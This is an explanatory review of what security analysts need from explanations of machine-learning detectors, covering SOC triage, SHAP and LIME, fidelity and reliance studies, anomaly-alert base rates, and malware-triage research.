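# What Security Analysts Need Explained: Task-Specific Requirements for Machine-Learning Detectors

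## Alerts, analysts and explanations of a detector's output

Machine-learning detectors are programs that learn from past data to label network events, files or user accounts as suspicious or benign. Organisations run them alongside hand-written detection rules, and people decide how to respond to the results. Researchers in explainable machine learning for security study what information should accompany a detector's output to help those people decide well. The information needed may differ between tasks such as anomaly detection, which flags departures from normal activity; malware triage, which sorts suspicious files; and attack attribution, which links an attack to whoever carried it out.

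Most of the people concerned work in or with a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems, reviews alerts and starts the response to attacks. Learned detectors are common there. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), with 444 respondents, found that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have integrated them into a defined workflow.

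### From log entry to decision

In a hypothetical case, a laptop in a company's finance department sends four gigabytes at two in the morning to an internet address that no machine in the company has contacted before. The firewall logs the connection. A detector turns the log entry into features, which are measured properties such as the volume of data, the rarity of the destination and whether the laptop is a known machine. The model uses these features to compute a score of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is above the company's threshold of 0.70, so the detector raises an alert, a notice that something may be an attack. The alert waits in a queue in the SIEM (security information and event management system), the central store for logs and alerts.

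A tier-1 analyst picks up the alert and does triage, the quick first decision to close it, investigate it or escalate it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes this work from a 14-month field study in which two researchers worked shifts as tier-1 analysts in a university's SOC. For a typical alert, they looked up the external address in threat-intelligence services, which list addresses known from earlier attacks. They searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had contacted it, identified the device from the network's address records, and looked up its owner in another system. Then they wrote up the ticket. They spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs, and only a small fraction of the time judging alerts.

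If the laptop's owner had just switched on a new backup service, the alert would be a false positive because there was no attack, even though the detector was right that the traffic was unusual. Legitimate activity that matches what the detector looks for is called a benign trigger. If the owner had known nothing about the upload, the analyst would have escalated the alert to tier 2, which handles incident response by reconstructing what happened, connecting related events and containing the damage. Tier 3 hunts for threats that no alert has caught and does forensic work. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) adds the SOC's manager as a fourth tier.

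The people who build and maintain the model are outside the tiers. They choose its features, retrain it and investigate its mistakes, and may work in another department or for a vendor. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey paper in security research), distinguish these model designers from model users such as analysts. They count adversaries as a third audience, because an attacker who sees why a detector flagged a file learns something about how to evade it next time.

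Real attacks are rare among security alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large SOC in which about 0.01% of daily alerts belonged to true attacks. At that rate, an analyst who closed every alert unread would be right 9,999 times in 10,000 but would miss every attack. The share of correct decisions is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation is useful enough to justify the time analysts spend reading it.

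### Kinds of explanation

Two kinds of information might help an analyst with the laptop. Model rationale explains why the model gave its output, for instance that the rarity of the destination raised the score. Event context describes what happened in the monitored system, including whose laptop it is, what it normally does and what else occurred that night. This distinction follows *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, in which Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners. The practitioners wanted explanations both to check whether a model is correct and to understand the security event.

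Feature attribution, the most widely used form of model rationale, scores how much each input feature pushed the model towards its output. It is unrelated to attributing an attack to a culprit. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a log line recording a failed password for the invalid user "admin". LIME, a common attribution method, picks out "Failed password", "invalid user" and "admin". SHAP, the other common method, gives high values to "invalid user", "admin" and the source address. An analyst could have read all of this in the log line itself, but the ranking adds which parts most influenced the model.

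A confidence score is a single number, such as 90% confidence that a file is malicious. It helps an analyst order the queue but doesn't describe the file. Analysts can take a 90% score to mean that nine in ten such files are malicious only if the designers have checked the scores against outcomes. A third type of explanation is similar past cases, such as three known malware files that the new file resembles. A fourth is the object's history, such as earlier attacks in which the same file turned up. Both similar cases and history can provide event context, especially when the record includes what analysts concluded at the time.

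Counterfactual explanations give a small change to the input that would have reversed the detector's output. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022), a second survey that also ran its own tests, shows one for a sequence of log events from a data-storage system. The explanation method, DeepAID, kept the first ten events and replaced the eleventh, an error in a process that handles data packets, with "Verification succeeded". The detector classified the altered sequence as normal, so the analyst knows which event to look at.

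The university SOC used an AI agent, built on a large language model, to perform the lookups described above and draft a report presenting the evidence as an analyst would. The analyst still closed the ticket and was responsible for the decision. Such a report consists largely of event context, so it can be entirely accurate about the laptop but contain nothing about how the detector arrived at 0.75.

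Most of these are local explanations, which concern one output. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many inputs, such as which features a malware classifier relies on most across a collection of files. This is more useful to a designer deciding whether to deploy the classifier than to an analyst examining one file. Researchers also distinguish built-in explanations from post-hoc ones, which are produced after the fact. In a small decision tree, the path to the answer is itself the explanation. A large neural network has no such path, so a separate method has to estimate what mattered. Built-in explanations can still be hard to understand. Nadeem and colleagues cite a decision tree that its designers called interpretable although nothing limited its size, and studies that made a readable model unreadable by replacing feature names with integers.

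### How SHAP and LIME score features

SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payout fairly among players who earned it together. The features are the players, and the payout is the gap between this alert's score and the model's average score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give feature $i$ the value

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_x(S\cup\{i\})-f_x(S)\bigr].$$

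Here $F$ is the set of all features, and $f_x(S)$ is the score to expect when only the features in $S$ have the values seen in this alert and the others remain unknown. The bracket is the change in that expected score when feature $i$ joins the set. The change depends on which features are already in, so the formula averages it over every order in which the features could enter. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The results satisfy

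$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i \phi_i,$$

where the base value $\phi_0$ is the model's expected output before any feature is known.

For the laptop, let the base score be 0.10. The rare destination contributes +0.45, the volume of data +0.25 and the fact that the laptop is a known host −0.05:

$$0.10+0.45+0.25-0.05=0.75.$$

Each of these numbers is an average over the orders in which the features can enter. Suppose the rare destination raises the score by 0.30 when it enters before the volume and by 0.60 when it enters after. Each order is equally common, so the destination's value is 0.45. The volume adds 0.10 on its own and 0.40 once the destination is in, which averages to 0.25. The combination of a lot of data and a new destination matters in this model, but the two separate bars on an analyst's screen don't show that. An analyst might also infer from the bars that removing only the destination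 would lower the score by 0.45, when it would actually fall by 0.60, to 0.15.

The more serious gap is that the sum doesn't show facts about the event, such as whether the destination belongs to a thief or a backup company, what was in the four gigabytes, or whether the owner started the transfer. The 0.75 is also not the probability of an attack, unless someone has calibrated the score. The numbers account for the model's output relative to an average, so an analyst who has read them still has to do all the lookups.

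Calculating SHAP values exactly becomes impractical as the number of features grows, so SHAP software estimates them, often by assuming that features vary independently. Security features seldom do, so the estimates can depend partly on the model's output for combinations of feature values that never occur on a real network.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining the individual predictions of any classifier. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation, and they describe the detector's behaviour only for inputs close to the original.

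### Fidelity, usefulness and better decisions

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, whether or not it helps a person, so researchers can measure it without asking anyone. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) remove the $k$ features that an explanation ranks highest, usually by setting them to zero. They then run the model again to see how the score for the original label changes. If those features mattered, the score falls quickly as $k$ grows. An explanation that ranked "known host" first for the laptop would fail this test at $k = 1$, because removing that feature raises the score from 0.75 to 0.80.

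They applied the test to six explanation methods and four security models. On an Android malware detector, the area under the curve of falling scores, where smaller is better, was 0.446 for Integrated Gradients, which uses the network's internal workings, 0.580 for LIME and 0.891 for SHAP. So an attribution designed to add up to the output can still do badly at identifying the features the output depends on. One weakness of the test is that zeroing a file's main features may make it unlike anything the model saw in training, and the score may drop for that reason.

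The methods also disagreed with one another. For a model that finds vulnerabilities in source code, all six produced different top-ten lists. Bhusal and colleagues found the same problem with a single anomalous log sequence, where three methods gave the first event the highest relevance while others counted it as evidence against an anomaly. An analyst who sees only one method's output cannot tell that the others disagree.

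A high-fidelity explanation is not necessarily a sensible one. In all four security tasks, Warnecke and colleagues found artefacts of the training data that contributed strongly to the predictions but were unrelated to security. A faithful explanation exposes such features, which helps a designer who can retrain the model, but an analyst with an alert to close learns only that the prediction relied on an irrelevant feature.

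Perceived usefulness is a separate matter, which researchers study by asking people. Bhusal and colleagues showed a malware expert the top features that several explanation methods had found for malicious PDF files. The expert wanted to use only the methods that ranked the average position of images first, and would have discarded the others. The expert was judging whether each method agreed with their own knowledge, so a method could pass even if it explained the model wrongly, as long as its output matched what the expert expected.

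Whether explanations lead to better decisions is a separate question, and answering it requires cases with known answers and a comparison between people who have the explanation and people who do not. The usual measure is reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes reliance, which is what a person does with a system's advice, from trust, which is an attitude towards the system. Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, for example escalating the backup as a theft, or leaving a real theft alone because the detector scored it low. Underreliance means rejecting a correct output. Appropriate reliance requires telling correct outputs from wrong ones and acting accordingly.

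To measure this, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) has people make a decision, see the advice and then decide again. This allows a strict definition of overreliance, in which a person who was right switches after seeing wrong advice. The design does not fit a SOC well, because analysts there usually see the alert before they can form a view of their own.

Research on AI advice in general gives little reason to assume that explanations help people rely on it appropriately. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concludes from earlier experiments that feature-importance explanations rarely produce appropriate reliance and sometimes reduce it. A newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. These averages can mislead, because participants overrode wrong advice 40.0%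 of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, and there was no sign that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad. Security analysts may behave differently from the participants in such research, since 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

Security research has seldom tested explanations with users. Nadeem and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers and classed 58% of the work as assistance for model users. Only 14% of the reviewed literature included a user study, with a median of eight participants. In 17 cases, the intended reader of the explanation was not specified. That omission matters if Rastogi and colleagues are right that a tier-1 analyst needs a short statement of why an alert is probably malicious, while a tier-3 threat hunter may want the model's reasoning in technical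 detail.

The central question is therefore which explanation a particular person needs for a particular decision. A useful answer is an explanation requirement, a testable statement of what an explanation must let a given person do in a given task. For the laptop, the requirement might be that a tier-1 analyst can establish within two minutes, from the alert page alone, who owns the machine and whether the upload has an approved purpose. Even faithful SHAP values for that alert would not meet this requirement.

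## What analysts need explained about an anomaly alert

Suppose the detector that flagged the finance laptop had learned only from a record of what the company's machines usually do, with no examples of data theft. Anomaly detectors typically work this way. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) traces the idea to a 1980 report by James P. Anderson on catching "masqueraders", people who use someone else's account. An impostor adds activity to the account, so Anderson proposed looking for use at odd hours and for abnormal frequency, volume or patterns of access.

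### Learning what is normal

The designers first choose a baseline: whose past behaviour counts as normal, over what period and by which measures. In the simplest detectors the baseline is an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and a new value $x$ gets a score for its distance from the average:

$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

If the laptop has uploaded about 300 megabytes a night over the past month, with a standard deviation of 100, then an upload of 4,000 megabytes scores 37, and almost any threshold would catch it. Other finance laptops at the end of a quarter might average 3,000 megabytes with a standard deviation of 1,000. The same upload scores 1 against that baseline and triggers no alert. Both baselines are valid, but an analyst who sees only the score can't tell which one the detector used. An intruder may also have been active while the designers collected their data,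 in which case the baseline includes the intruder's traffic.

Larger models replace the average with a prediction. A neural network takes in the context of an event and gives a probability to each kind of event that could occur there. If it gave probability $p$ to the kind of event that occurred, a common score is $-\ln p$, which is about 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 and 5.3 when $p$ is 0.005. The score measures how poorly the event fits the pattern of earlier ones, and its calculation doesn't take harm into account.

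### Unusual activity and the semantic gap

Microsoft's security staff ran into this when they built detectors for the company's Azure cloud. Attackers often disguise their tools with names close to those of ordinary programs, such as ccalc.exe for the Windows calculator, calc.exe. *Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection* (Siva Kumar, Wicker and Swann, 2017) describes a detector for such near-matches. It flagged psping.exe, which resembles ping.exe, but investigators found that this was a popular utility Microsoft's engineers were using. Most of the detector's alerts were false positives, even though they fitted the security experts' definition of attacker activity.

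Some legitimate activity looks almost identical to an attack. Azure's engineers were supposed to request administrator rights through an approval system, but while debugging they often skipped it and gave themselves the rights, as attackers do after breaking in. Explaining the detector's output would not have helped analysts tell the two apart, because the records hardly differed. Siva Kumar and colleagues recommend enforcing the approval procedure before building the detector.

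In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few network operators used machine-learning anomaly detectors after years of research. Part of their answer was what they called the semantic gap, the distance between what a model measures and what an analyst needs to know about the event. They argued that researchers tended to stop once a system could reliably find departures from its normal profile, without turning that result into something an operator could act on. Operators want to know what a departure means, and that depends partly on local policy, which a model trained only on traffic has no access to. Activity that is fine at a university may be banned in a company, and departments within one organisation may have different rules.

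Newer work keeps the same separation. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) treats finding an anomaly in an employee's activity and the inquiry that confirms or refutes it as separate steps, and cautions that an influential feature does not show malicious intent. *ProvAgent* (2026), a system in which AI agents check alerts about computer activity, has its agents compare each suspect item with similar benign ones and tells them that a mismatch alone is not grounds for flagging it.

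### What an explanation can add when attacks are rare

The semantic gap would matter less if attacks were common. Take 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector that catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the benign ones. It raises 99 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so the chance that a given alert is real is

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alert})=\frac{99}{99+1{,}000}\approx 9\%.$$

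Detecting every attack instead of 99 in 100 would barely change the share of alerts that are real, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 50%. Axelsson made this argument using a small installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even with perfect detection, its false-positive rate must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of alerts to be real. Axelsson expected that at much higher rates, the person on duty would learn to ignore every alert.

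An analyst who opens one of the 1,099 alerts in the invented example therefore starts from odds of 99 to 1,000. An explanation $E$ changes those odds only to the extent that it appears more often with true alerts than with false ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid E)}{P(\text{benign}\mid E)}=\frac{99}{1{,}000}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{attack})}{P(E\mid\text{benign})}.$$

Suppose "rare destination" is the top feature in the attribution for 90% of the true alerts and 90% of the false ones. The last ratio is then 1, and the chance of an attack stays at 9% after the analyst reads the explanation. Now suppose the alert page shows whether the transfer matches a service the company has approved, and there is no match for 90% of the true alerts but only 5% of the false ones. Then 89 true alerts and 50 false ones have no match, and 64% of these are attacks. The other 960 alerts still include about ten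 attacks, so the analyst can put them lower in the queue but can't close them unread.

Feature attributions for anomaly alerts will tend to be about as likely in a false alarm as in an attack, a ratio of 1, because unusual activity triggers every alert, whether or not there was an attack. They can still save time. An analyst who sees "rare destination" and recognises the new backup supplier's address can close the alert at once, although the deciding fact comes from the analyst's memory.

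The Azure team had a detector for logins from unusual places, such as Sydney for a user who always logs in from New York. Its first version had a false-positive rate of 28%, which came to 280 million suspicious logins. The team then added rules to recognise company proxies, mobile-phone networks and likely travel, and the rate fell below 0.001%. The added information helped distinguish travellers from thieves. The false-positive rate doesn't measure how many stolen accounts the rules may have hidden.

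### False alarms and benign triggers

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) give the most detailed account of how analysts make this distinction. They surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 respondents agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and two disagreed. One lead analyst put the share at 99%. In the interviews, however, practitioners separated false alarms, which have no real security event behind them, from benign triggers, where the rule correctly detects legitimate activity. Alerts about outdated versions of Java are typical benign triggers, because the detection is correct but many companies keep running those versions anyway. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the supposed false positives are benign triggers, so a 99% rate does not measure how well the technology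 works.

The two can be hard to tell apart. One customer sold a product that an analyst guessed was a folding table. Every sale put the words "drop table" into the network traffic, which set off an alert for SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a database. The rule correctly matched the text, but there was no attack. An anomaly detector flags activity that is unlike the past, which includes legitimate new activity. Most of its false positives should therefore be benign triggers, and analysts learn nothing new from an explanation that only confirms the activity was unusual.

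In the interviews, analysts usually resolved an alert using a fact that wasn't in the detector's data. One team investigated a flood of ICMP traffic (network diagnostic messages) and eventually learned that someone had installed a new security tool without telling them. The networking team, who sat next to them, hadn't known either. Another team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to a second company before finding out that the customer had just bought that company. A third had been misled by a customer's network going quiet on Fridays, when its staff didn't work.

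Alahmadi and colleagues derive five desirable qualities for alerts from these complaints, with the acronym REACT. A reliable alert avoids features that are too broad or go out of date quickly, such as the web domains that malware uses. An explainable alert gives reasons that people without AI training can follow, so that they know when to use their own judgement instead. An analytical tool supports the questions analysts ask for themselves, and a contextual one brings in facts about the network and the business, such as working hours. A transferable detector adapts to each organisation. The proposals concern machine-learning tools, but only two survey respondents used any, and the interviews were mainly about rule-based products. The researchers recruited participants through professional contacts, and what participants reported using may differ from what they actually use. Checking this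 would require an exercise with real alarms.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) classified 14.4 million network alerts from the SOC of an American supercomputing centre, counting what the interviewees had estimated. Only 1,114 alerts belonged to successful attacks, 27% were failed attempts, and at least 49% were benign triggers. Penetration tests that the centre paid outside contractors to run accounted for 2.7 million of the benign triggers, and notices that logging had failed accounted for 2.6 million. Hand-written rules raised these alerts, so the shares may not hold for a learned detector.

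The causes of anomaly alerts are likely to be hard to find too. Even with help from two of the SOC's analysts, Yang and colleagues could not explain 24% of the alerts. The most persistent "attacker" they found, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up and never documented. The network alerts also missed four of the 11 successful attacks they examined, and all four involved compromised accounts. Explanations attached to alerts don't help analysts find intruders whose activity looks too normal to trigger an alert.

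Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested how a high share of false alerts affects the people who judge them. They analysed results from 51 volunteers recruited at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, mainly through computing courses and mailing lists. Each volunteer judged 50 simulated alerts, each about an account that had logged in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time. Half the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. Median precision, the share of escalated alerts that were real, was 0.80 in the first group and 0.33 in the second. The median time to complete the task was 13.4 minutes in the first group and 18.8 minutes in the second. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of true alerts they escalated.

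Much of the gap in precision follows from the base rate. Someone who escalates 80% of true alerts and 20% of false ones would, given 25 of each, escalate 20 true alerts and 5 false ones, a precision of 0.80. Given 7 true alerts and 43 false ones, the same person would escalate about 6 true alerts and 9 false ones, and precision would fall to 0.39 with no change in skill. The median share of correct decisions was almost the same in the two groups, at 0.74 and 0.76. The extra time is better evidence that false alerts affected people, unless false alerts simply take longer to judge, a possibility Layman and Roden left for further analysis.

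Their alerts also came with plenty of context about the event. The page showed the type of internet provider and the likelihood that the user was on a VPN, which can make a login appear to come from another city. A playbook listed typical travel times. Both groups had all of this context, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. Only trials that vary the help people receive, such as those with an interactive assistant, can measure that.

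### Four requirements for an anomaly alert

To decide how to handle an anomaly alert, an analyst needs to know the baseline, how the activity departed from it, which benign causes would produce the same pattern, and what check would show whether the activity is benign.

For the laptop, the baseline might be this machine's own uploads over the past 30 nights. SHAP's base value is no substitute, because it may come from data unrelated to this machine. The explanation should state the departure in the units of the event, for example 4 gigabytes against a usual 300 megabytes, sent to an address no company machine had contacted before. SOC practitioners in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) similarly wanted written analyses of alerts to include trends and comparisons, because they considered isolated log entries insufficient to show that behaviour was anomalous.

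The same practitioners said they often can't tell whether an alert is a false positive without knowing the machine's role and whether the traffic is business-related, which is why an explanation should list possible benign causes. A new backup service, a move to another file store and quarter-end reporting would all produce a large upload to a new address, and the company's closed tickets and change records would show which of these happen there. But a plausible benign cause may lead an analyst to close an alert about a real theft, so the list has to include the check that would tell the two apart.

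Liu and Wang (2026), in *HESP*, show how much depends on the choice of check. In their example, a web service has a spike of failed logins and errors. It looks like an attacker trying stolen passwords, but an authorised vulnerability scan or an administration page left open to the public could produce the same symptoms. A threat-intelligence lookup, one of the routine steps in the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, may label the main source address malicious, but that result fits three of the possible causes. Reading the administration page's configuration is cheap and settles one cause immediately. Their software ranks each check $a$ by its expected information gain divided by its cost, where the gain is

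$$\mathrm{EIG}(a)=H(p)-\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,H\bigl(p(\cdot\mid o,a)\bigr).$$

$H(p)$ is the uncertainty about the cause before the check, and the sum is the uncertainty left afterwards, averaged over the possible results $o$. A check that gives the same result under every cause has a gain of zero, just as an explanation common to true and false alerts leaves the odds unchanged. In one run, the software started with nine causes at 11% each. After two checks came back normal, three causes remained at about 33% each, and the configuration check then raised the probability that the exposed page was the cause to 97%. The alerts were simulated with a known set of causes, and the software was guiding a language model, so the result supports the logic of the requirement but doesn't show how much it would help people.

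A researcher could extend the two-minute test of the laptop alert to cover all four requirements. The test would ask the analyst to name the comparison period, say how far the activity departed from normal, list the legitimate causes that could explain it, and pick the record that would confirm or rule out those causes.

### PROVEX and alerts on system activity

PROVEX (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) is a recent attempt to explain anomaly alerts in a form analysts could use. It builds on KAIROS, a detector that turns a computer's activity log into a graph. The nodes are processes, files and network addresses, and each event, such as a process reading a file, is a timestamped edge between two of them. A neural network predicts each event's type from the two nodes' earlier activity, and the prediction error is the event's anomaly score. KAIROS combines the scores over 15-minute windows, links anomalous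 windows that involve the same nodes, and raises an alert if the total is high enough. The alert includes a small graph of the suspicious nodes and the events connecting them.

PROVEX selects the 25 highest-scoring events in each window and applies three methods adapted from earlier research. GraphMask searches for a small set of edges that is enough to reproduce the high anomaly score. GNNExplainer takes one event at a time and scores the edges around it. Both give a single answer, but a log often supports several. For example, a process start and the file access that follows may each account for the same anomaly. VA-TGExplainer averages over many possible sets of edges. It also calculates how uncertain each edge's importance is, but the final report omits the uncertainty.

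Dhanuka and Rastogi tested the system on one attack against one computer, using a public dataset from the US defence research agency DARPA. Of 118,635 events, 10,833 scored above the threshold. In the main attack window, the edge GraphMask ranked highest was nginx, a web server, starting bash, a program that runs typed commands. When they deleted that edge and ran the detector again, the anomaly score fell by 78% and the alert disappeared. The next two edges were a link from bash to a file in a temporary folder and its connection to an outside address. Deleting either one also removed the alert, lowering the score by 52% and 41% respectively. Deleting two low-ranked edges changed the score by 3% and 1%.

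They also report two fidelity measures for GNNExplainer. Comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's output when the important edges are removed, was 0.82. Sufficiency, the drop when only those edges are kept, was 0.15. This is a good result under that definition, where lower is better, but elsewhere the paper treats high sufficiency as good.

All of these results concern the model. Dhanuka and Rastogi judged usefulness by their own assessment and feedback from peers, not a trial with analysts. They found that the output led straight to the web server starting bash. That is convincing for this attack, because anyone who knows web servers would find the event alarming. But KAIROS had already included it in the graph that came with the alert, so PROVEX's contribution was to rank it first.

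The model was harder to explain in a window after the attack, when it flagged rare but harmless events, such as a maintenance process behaving atypically. PROVEX explained these alerts by highlighting somewhat unusual edges, which was faithful to the model. Dhanuka and Rastogi concede that such an explanation might justify a false positive, but argue that it could also help an analyst notice the model's mistake. The analyst would have to know about the maintenance to notice it, and PROVEX doesn't supply the benign causes or a check that would reveal them. A trial with analysts would need to include alerts like these alongside real attacks.

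## What malware triage requires of an explanation

Suppose the analyst traces the finance laptop's upload to a program that nobody in the company recognises. A malware detector can score the file, but someone still has to decide whether the program is malicious, which known malware family it belongs to and what it can do. A reverse engineer, who works out how a program behaves without its source code, may also have to choose which part to read first.

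The time available for these decisions varies widely. *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (Aonzo, Han and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which professional analysts often judged a file in under 30 seconds. *FINER* (He, Lou and colleagues, 2023) puts the time for reverse engineering one sample at roughly 92 minutes. An explanation that takes two minutes to read is too slow for a quick verdict, but worthwhile if it saves a reverse engineer ten minutes.

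### Verdict, family and capability

Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 professional analysts at 18 companies for *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*. One mainly wanted file fingerprints, addresses and domain names to block. Twelve studied what samples did so they could write detection rules, sort samples into families or report to clients. Seven tracked the techniques attackers used across campaigns, and one said too little about the job to be classified.

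Analysts often run a suspicious program in a sandbox, an isolated system that logs what the program does. Much of the log is ordinary activity. One interviewee warned that people need to know what normal Windows and Adobe behaviour looks like before they can interpret the log, and that many make mistakes because they don't. To support a verdict, an explanation has to pick out the events that legitimate software rarely produces. It also has to help an analyst conclude that a file is harmless, which a list of suspicious features can't do.

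If the file belongs to a known family, analysts can reuse earlier work, and they usually give such variants a low priority. Fourteen of the 21 analysts said that recognising a variant was still hard. Feature attributions for a "malicious" score are little help with this, because the features that best separate malware from ordinary software may be common to many families. The analyst needs to see the closest earlier samples, the code or network behaviour they share with the file, and how they differ from it. A mistaken match could lead analysts to give new malware a low priority.

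Clients also ask whether a program can log keystrokes, take screenshots or accept remote commands. A sandbox log is incomplete evidence of these capabilities. Some malware does nothing harmful if the machine's language, time zone or other settings don't match its target, and 15 of the analysts ran samples for less than five minutes. An explanation of capability should therefore cite the logged event or code behind each claim. It should also distinguish what the program did from what its code would let it do, since a sandbox run without keylogging doesn't prove that the program can't log keys.

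### What reverse engineers read first

In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) had 16 experienced reverse engineers re-enact a recent job and asked them about their choices. Only five analysed malware, while the other 11 looked for exploitable flaws, but both groups followed much the same process.

The participants began by asking what the program broadly did and where the interesting parts might be. Fifteen listed its text strings and its calls to the operating system, and seven ran it. Then they asked how a particular part worked, and skimmed the code for cues. One malware analyst saw the names of well-known websites in a function, then calls that open connections, then a check on the result, and inferred that the malware was testing for internet access. Finally, they tested specific guesses. A participant who suspected that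 an encryption routine was Blowfish, a published algorithm, ran a public version and the malware on the same file of zeros and compared the results. After getting answers like this, participants went back to skimming with better questions. They read line by line only when the code was simple or hard to run, and nobody read more than 50 lines that way.

The 16 engineers mostly relied on past experience to decide where to look. Without it, they used simple rules, such as starting with the largest function or skipping one that the program refers to a hundred times, because it is probably a routine error check. An explanation that ranks functions could improve on these rules, but it only shows engineers where to look, and they must still work out what each function does. Each entry therefore needs a location, the cue that makes it interesting (a string, a call or a constant) and, ideally, a guess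 that a short experiment could refute. All 16 preferred tools that connected results to specific lines of code, and none used the separate command that prints a program's strings without showing where the code uses them.

Malware analysts may want this information later than Votipka and colleagues' participants did. Most of the analysts Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed began by running the sample or taking a limited look at the file. They read the code in detail afterwards, often because the sample had revealed too little. An analyst who has only a sandbox log probably needs an explanation that points to events in that log, and doesn't need the list of functions until they start reading the code.

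### How experts and novices judged files

Aonzo and colleagues used an online game to study the basic verdict, whether a program is malicious or benign. Players had 60 minutes to classify 20 Windows programs, 11 malicious and nine benign, from sandbox reports. Each report started blank, and players could open up to 15 sections, eight about the file itself, such as its digital signature, and seven about its behaviour when run, such as network traffic. A correct answer earned 20 points, minus one for each non-empty section opened, and a wrong answer earned nothing. This gave players a reason to open only the sections they expected to need.

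The analysis covered 38 experts, most of them from industry, and 72 novices, students with some training but no years of practice. Experts classified an average of 16.1 files correctly, or 80%, and took 29 minutes. Novices got 13.7 right, or 69%, in 44 minutes. Someone who called every file malicious would have got 11 right. The experts' advantage came from reading much the same evidence faster and better. Both groups opened about four sections per file, but experts spent an average of 11 seconds on each and novices 20.

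The two groups also had the same five favourite sections: network traffic, antivirus results, processes, file activity and the digital signature. The section both opened least was resources, which lists the icons, menus and other data packed into a program.

Only four of the reports contained antivirus results, and in two of them the results were misleading. In one, five antivirus engines had flagged WinDirStat, a harmless program that measures disk use. Among players who opened the results, 82% of experts but only a third of novices still called it benign. The novices seem to have relied too heavily on the antivirus results, although WinDirStat also reads many files, which can resemble ransomware. In the other, the researchers had reset the antivirus results for a piece of spyware so that no engine flagged it. All 28 experts who looked at those results still recognised the file as malicious,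 as did 80% of the novices.

Benign files were harder to judge than malware. Experts misjudged about 26% of benign files and 15% of malicious ones, while novices misjudged 43% and 25%. One of the hardest was a harmless tool that the researchers wrote. It opened websites when the user pressed certain keys, so it had to intercept keystrokes as a keylogger does, and more than half the experts got it wrong. An explanation that highlighted the interception would have been faithful to a suspicious score, but it would have made the mistake more likely because analysts would still not have known the tool's legitimate purpose.

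Aonzo and colleagues add that experts opened more sections for benign files because they had to rule out every sign of malice. The reasoning is plausible, but the figures support it only weakly. The test statistic for the difference is only −0.6, and the average for benign files is 17.4 sections, which can't be a count per file because a report has only 15.

Players also judged their own accuracy poorly. At the end, they said how many answers they were unsure of, and 49% of the experts had made more mistakes than the number they gave. An analyst's confidence in a verdict is therefore a doubtful sign that an explanation helped.

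### Evidence that models use and analysts skip

To compare people with detectors, Aonzo and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a neural network on 21,944 sandbox reports. The models did about as well as an average expert on the game's files, with 17 and 16 correct. The researchers then used SHAP to rank the 13 report sections that both people and models could use. They left out the two antivirus sections because they had used antivirus results to label the training data. These are some of the ranks, with 1 as the most important:

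| Report section | Experts | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Network traffic | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Processes | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| File activity | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Digital signature | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Resources | 13 | 1 | 1 |

So it seems an explanation can be faithful to a model and still point to evidence an analyst wouldn't use. The game provides good evidence for part of this. The researchers found in the training reports that malware often hides executable code or large blocks of data in its resources. One malicious program in the game did so, and 96% of the experts who classified it correctly had never opened the resources section. Another had sections with non-standard names, and 91% of the experts who classified it correctly had not looked there.

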